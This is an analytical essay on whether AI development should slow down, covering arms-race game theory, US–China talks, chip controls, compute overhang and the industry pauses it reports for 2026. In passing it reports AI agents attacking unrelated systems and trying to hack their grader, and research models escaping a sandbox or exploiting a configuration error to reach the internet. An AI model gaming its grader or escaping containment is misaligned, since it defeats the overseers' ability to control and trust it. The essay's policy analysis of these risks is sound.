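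Below 0.45, then, the game is still an arms race, and each side should build regardless of what the other does. Above 0.9, neither side should build, even if the other recklessly goes ahead. Grace compares this to the whole world not eating sand, which requires no treaty because nobody wants to eat it.

When the risk of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent, each side does best by doing what the other does. Both sides can keep holding back if each expects the other to, but a little distrust can end that restraint. At a 50 percent risk, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will build is below 20 percent. At a 60 percent risk, that limit rises to 50 percent.

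Few researchers put the risk near 0.45. The median answer in the survey that Samuel cites was 5 percent, which would mean an ordinary arms race under Grace's numbers. But Grace made those numbers up and set extinction as no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is a loss of 100 units and everything else stays the same, the lower threshold falls to about 0.08. The upper one stays at 0.9, because a player who holds back while the other builds faces the disaster anyway. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as losing to China, and who puts the risk at 10 percent, should therefore hold back if China will and race if it won't. The executive's question is the right one for such a person, but he answered it too quickly.

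The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is hard to believe if racing makes both sides careless. Suppose again that extinction is a loss of 100 units and that one side building alone creates a 10 percent risk of it. Holding back alone becomes the better choice if a race would raise the risk above 18 percent, because the extra danger would then be worse for that side than losing the race. Nobody knows how much a race adds to the risk, so this argument supports measuring that increase more than it supports slowing down alone.

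### How safety work could help a rival

Samuel next replies that if a country takes time to solve safety problems, its rival may adopt the solutions. She quotes Grace's claim that pursuing safety aggressively can get the other side "halfway to full safety", which is worth much more than the lost chance of winning. Grace based this claim on a separate spreadsheet model, and Samuel leaves out the model's assumptions.

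In this model, each side divides its effort between safety and making AI more capable. Unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into capability, and if it wins, it is somewhat more likely to waste or misuse the result. If the other side also ignores safety, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing first, but if it works only on safety, it has no chance. Half of each side's safety work carries over to the other. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to work only on safety and let the rival win.

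The "halfway" result thus restates the assumption that half the safety work carries over to the rival's AI. On the simplest reading, that AI then has a 3.5 percent chance of causing doom instead of 7 percent. If only a tenth of the work carried over, the chance would be 6.3 percent. If none did, a side that worked only on safety would be certain to lose the race and would protect nobody.

Some safety work does reach rivals, because researchers publish it and anyone can copy it. But a method designed for one company's AI models may not suit another's, and a rival in a hurry may not bother with it. Grace says her own models of the race are flawed in many ways, though better than the intuitions that make people favour racing. They support her modest claim that the better choice is far from obvious. Samuel's readers see only the conclusion, so it looks firmer to them than it is.

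### Could the two countries agree?

Grace also argued that if the United States would gladly slow down but can't because China would rush ahead, then China is well placed to propose a mutual slowdown, which the United States would accept. Samuel repeats the argument and adds that coordination has worked before, with nuclear non-proliferation.

The nuclear precedent has turned out better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine countries have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all the others have promised not to build them, and international inspectors check their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and tested a bomb.

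But the treaty let five countries keep their weapons, including the United States and the Soviet Union, whose combined stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. It is a better model for keeping dangerous AI from spreading to more countries than for persuading the two leading countries to slow down. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is closer to what Samuel wants. Both countries gave up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

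Inspection matters because an agreement that nobody can check may be worse than none. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention against biological weapons that had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then expanded its programme in secret. In Grace's game, below the lower threshold, each side would like to sign an agreement and then build anyway. Between the two thresholds, each would want to keep the agreement, but only if it trusted the other to do the same. If nobody can verify compliance, Samuel's case for an agreement is therefore weak below the lower threshold and fragile between the two.

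One way round this is to limit the building of large data centres, which are much easier to count than training runs. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the two countries agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. AI that improves itself would need a huge amount of new capacity, so even this coarse limit should cause a significant delay. But the steady improvement in methods that Barnett describes would shrink the delay unless the limit became stricter.

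### Forcing China to slow down

For readers who doubt that China would ever agree to slow down, Samuel mentions that the United States could force it to with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. The Biden administration had introduced broad controls in October 2022, five months before the essay. Samuel warns that they might make diplomacy harder.

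The gap in computing power suggests that the controls have had some effect, though China might have lagged behind in chips without them. But the controls slow only China, and American companies could use the larger lead either to take more care or to go faster. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and once it can, the United States will no longer be able to slow it down by restricting them.

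*ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies an idea from international relations called the security dilemma. One country takes a step it sees as defensive, a rival sees it as aggression and responds, and both end up in a race neither wanted. The essay criticizes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has long supported chip controls. The worry is reasonable, but China might keep racing even if the controls ended, because it has its own commercial and military reasons to want advanced AI.

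### The proposal of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. The combination is logical because a country that is further ahead can be more careful without falling behind. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei thought these steps would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation.

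Beijing rejected the plan within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). In the state-run newspaper Global Times, technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

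A state newspaper chooses its experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think. Still, Xiang identified a real difficulty. Samuel had presented chip controls as an alternative for people who had given up on diplomacy, and she expected the two to conflict. Amodei tried to combine them, and Beijing responded mainly to the controls. Nobody had offered China a slowdown that bound both sides equally, so its refusal doesn't show whether it would accept one.

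The American government did not want to slow down either. President Donald Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead, and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. European governments said halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

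These reactions undermine Grace's suggestion that the United States would agree to a slowdown if China proposed one. That argument depends on the US government wanting to slow down and holding back only because of China, but in September 2026 the government wanted to win the race.

People who think it is misleading to call AI development a race can fairly reply that such statements help create the race they describe. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, also in Global Times, reports on Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate aimed to contain China. If that view is common in Beijing, American talk of winning makes restraint there less likely. But describing AI development as a race can be harmful and still reflect how governments behave, and the Americans who fear a one-sided slowdown are right that China has promised nothing in return.

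### Talks without a slowdown

Samuel also recommended exchanges between technical experts and small diplomatic steps to build trust, and these have gone better. In July 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and other scientists met in Shanghai and called for verifiable international limits on dangerous AI. In October 2026 the Brookings Institution in Washington hosted a discussion of practical ways for the US and Chinese governments to hold a dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

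The governments had agreed on such a dialogue two weeks after Amodei's essay, when President Xi Jinping visited the White House. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which both confirmed in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the next summit, in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that this involved no commitment to slow down. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

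At the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement limits how armies use AI but doesn't affect how fast companies improve it.

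The dispute over chips continued. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American restrictions would strain the friendlier relations, as Samuel had feared in 2023. If the exchange of testing methods survives, it could still help with a later slowdown, because neither country can check the other's progress without an agreed way to measure what a model can do.

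## Safety research first, and gradual progress instead of a pause

The third objection Samuel considers comes from people who work on making AI more capable, including some who say they care a lot about safety. They argue that nobody can learn to make advanced AI safe without advanced AI to experiment on. People who had only travelled by horse and cart, they say, could not have designed useful safety rules for a world full of cars, because they couldn't have anticipated that world. Someone who holds this view can accept that a slowdown is possible and that China would not exploit it, but still think the extra time would come too early to be of much use.

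Grace lists a bolder version among her objections. If safety work is most useful just before anyone builds a dangerous system, the best strategy might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. Developers would have to recognise that they were close to building a dangerous system before they built it. They would also have to stop with an extremely valuable product almost finished.

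### What researchers could study in 2023

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI when Samuel wrote, had answered the analogy in 2018. She thought people might well have invented seat belts, pedestrian-free roads, rules about which side to drive on, and turn-taking signals for busy junctions before cars existed. They did invent some of these. British law required carriages to keep left from 1835, and London put up a gas-lit traffic signal in 1868, though it exploded within weeks. Other improvements had to wait for real cars, since engineers learned to build bodies that absorb an impact largely by crashing them.

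The analogy also leaves out that people learned from cars one accident at a time. In Samuel's story of the atom-counting machine, people get no second attempt. Learning by building works well only while the failures stay small, which is a reason to take small steps.

Cotra and Grace replied more directly that the horse-and-cart stage was already over. Cotra told Samuel that she would have been more sympathetic to the objection ten years earlier, when nothing behaved as flexibly and strangely as large language models do. Grace said that researchers still had plenty to think about and could start with what was happening inside these systems. Even the people who build these systems can't fully explain how they work, so Samuel suggests understanding them before building something even harder to explain.

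Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment risks in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the situation is now completely different, and calls current models “an almost endless gold mine of insight” into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In effect, he thinks the third objection was right in 2023 but no longer is.

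Amodei's main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. No model from 2023 could have done this, so Amodei is right that researchers could not have studied it directly. But the boat-racing program on Krakovna's list had already failed in the same basic way, by going after points instead of doing what its designers wanted. Researchers in 2023 could study why AI systems pursue the score, but not everything a much more capable system would do to get it.

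Developers could still argue that a superintelligent system will differ from today's models as much as today's models differ from those of 2023. They may be right, but they could make the same argument at every stage, so it can't help anyone decide when to slow down.

A better reply is that slowing down helps only if safety work slows less than capabilities work. Suppose a dangerous system is four years away and researchers complete 100 useful safety projects a year, for a total of 400. If both kinds of work run at half speed, researchers have eight years but complete only 50 projects a year, so they still finish 400. If only capabilities work slows down, they finish 800. Slowing capabilities work would probably slow safety work somewhat, because the two share staff, chips and money, and outside researchers can't study a model that a company holds back. Legislators and schools would still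 benefit from the extra years, because their work does not depend on how fast the labs move.

### Three ways to spend twenty years

Samuel's own proposal is about whether transformative AI arrives suddenly or gradually. Suppose it is 20 years away. In one scenario, AI makes a huge leap over the next two years. In another, all capabilities work stops for 18 years and the leap comes in the two years after that. In the third, AI improves gradually over the whole 20 years. Cotra told Samuel that this would be better.

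Cotra compared investing more in safety to the early Covid-19 advice to "flatten the curve". Quarantine slowed infections so that they would not overwhelm hospitals, and Samuel writes that the investment would likewise slow AI enough for society to adapt. The comparison is useful because it distinguishes how much change AI brings from how fast the change comes. However, health officials could count hospital beds, whereas nobody knows how much change from AI a society can absorb in a year.

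Samuel finds the long pause frightening because computing power would keep improving while AI research stopped. This would create an overhang, in which computing power or better methods accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows 512-fold in 18 years. A developer could then train a far larger model on the first day after the pause than anyone could have afforded before it.

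Even so, the long pause has an advantage that Samuel doesn't mention. It would give safety researchers 18 years to study existing systems and governments 18 years to prepare. How useful that time would be depends on how far the third objection holds. If the systems of 2023 offered as much to study as Cotra and Grace believed, the time would be valuable, at least until the research reached diminishing returns. Gradual progress avoids those diminishing returns by giving researchers slightly more advanced systems to study. Supporting it for this reason means partly agreeing with the people who say that safety research needs better AI.

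In Cotra's ideal world, developers halt for five to ten years between small improvements. This seems to conflict with the warning about pauses, but the two are compatible if the improvements are small. On the same assumption about computing power, though, a given budget would buy nearly six times as much computing power after five years and 32 times as much after ten. Developers who used all of it would take a large step, so somebody would have to control both the size of each step and the wait before it. Her plan would also take much longer than the gradual scenario, since only two to four such halts fit in twenty years. Cotra did not expect any of this to happen.

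Ding offered companies a commercial reason to go slowly. Investment in safety could mean less public backlash and steadier profits, whereas a horrible accident might force a company to stop altogether. This makes sense for the industry as a whole, but a company that loses its customers to a faster rival may go out of business before it earns those profits.

### What builds up in six months

Overhang also affects much shorter pauses, because methods improve even when nobody trains a large model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold a year. If large training runs stopped for six months while research continued at its usual rate, methods would become about 2.4 times as efficient (roughly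 the square root of six). The first model after the pause would be about as capable as one trained with the old methods and 2.4 times as much computation.

Each doubling of computation adds only a roughly fixed amount of capability, so the first new model would not be 2.4 times as capable. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Six months of better methods would add about 0.15, or a seventh of that gap. Ordinary progress, which also includes larger training runs, adds about 0.28 in six months. More than half of the progress delayed by the pause would therefore arrive with the first new model. By this rough calculation, a six-month pause would leave AI a little less than three months behind where it would have been without one, and less than that if companies kept buying chips during the pause.

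The figure of 2.4 could easily be too high. The sixfold estimate depends on three families of Llama models from Meta, and the newest family gives a much faster rate, which the researchers find suspicious. The two older families suggest a four- or fivefold gain a year, or 2.0 to 2.2 in six months. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. The calculation also assumes that methods improve equally fast at every scale. If the biggest gains appear only in very large training runs, researchers without such runs would find fewer of those gains. The figure could also be too low, because the estimate dates from 2025 and Amodei says that AI has since begun to speed up AI research.

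A pause also takes effort to bring about. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the paper, has given this as one of his reasons for not working on a slowdown. He would rather put his limited resources into good alignment techniques than into trying to stop people from building artificial general intelligence. He describes this reason as specific to him, and it is sensible for someone with his skills. It matters less to a legislator or a journalist, who could not do the technical work.

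The six-month pause on large training runs proposed in the 2023 open letter would mainly postpone the next model, whereas Samuel wants AI to change less each year. To achieve that, a rule would have to slow the research itself or limit how much more capable each new model can be. Moving researchers from capabilities to safety would also help, because fewer improved methods would have accumulated by the end of a pause.

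The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has more recently proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, which is closer to Samuel's timescale. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Companies began to slow some of their work in the summer of 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

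Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Besides the incident at OpenAI, he was worried that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Like Samuel, he wanted progress to continue more slowly. But he hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, while her gradual path over a couple of decades might bring a much longer delay.

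Amodei's main competitors welcomed the proposal. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day and added that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Musk wrote only “Dario is right” (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted endorsements from the four biggest AI companies within nine hours. None of these statements committed a company to a particular speed.

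Eight days later OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the company then moved to offline training environments. The episode is evidence that a leading company can stop to repair a security failure, but it is weaker evidence that one will slow down as a precaution.

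Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This reassignment partly answers the worry that a slowdown would also reduce safety work.

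In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is presumably so small because research continues during the delay and matters much more in the model than when one training run starts.

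Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Safety researchers can use the model immediately, so the wait need not slow them down. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

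| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all office work | 37 days |
| Waiting 60–90 days with every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

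All these figures come from one model of how AI progress might accelerate, so they don't confirm one another. Lifland also stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. Still, none of the figures is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay “very substantial”. He is comparing it with the American companies' leads over one another, which are rarely more than a few months. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can use up a good part of one company's lead and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

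Some critics want a complete stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Lifland supports several of Amodei's measures but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing “both infeasible and undesirable”, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

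### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf (2026), a media scholar at George Washington University, objects to companies setting their own pace in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead at the time, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

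Karpf is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

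In November Amodei partly answered this criticism by asking for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators at every frontier company, and would let the government block dangerous training and releases. These laws would bind Anthropic too, but the head of an AI company proposed them, so Karpf's warning about letting the industry shape its own regulation still applies. Until such laws exist, the pace depends on voluntary promises, and Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment whenever a competitor gets too close.
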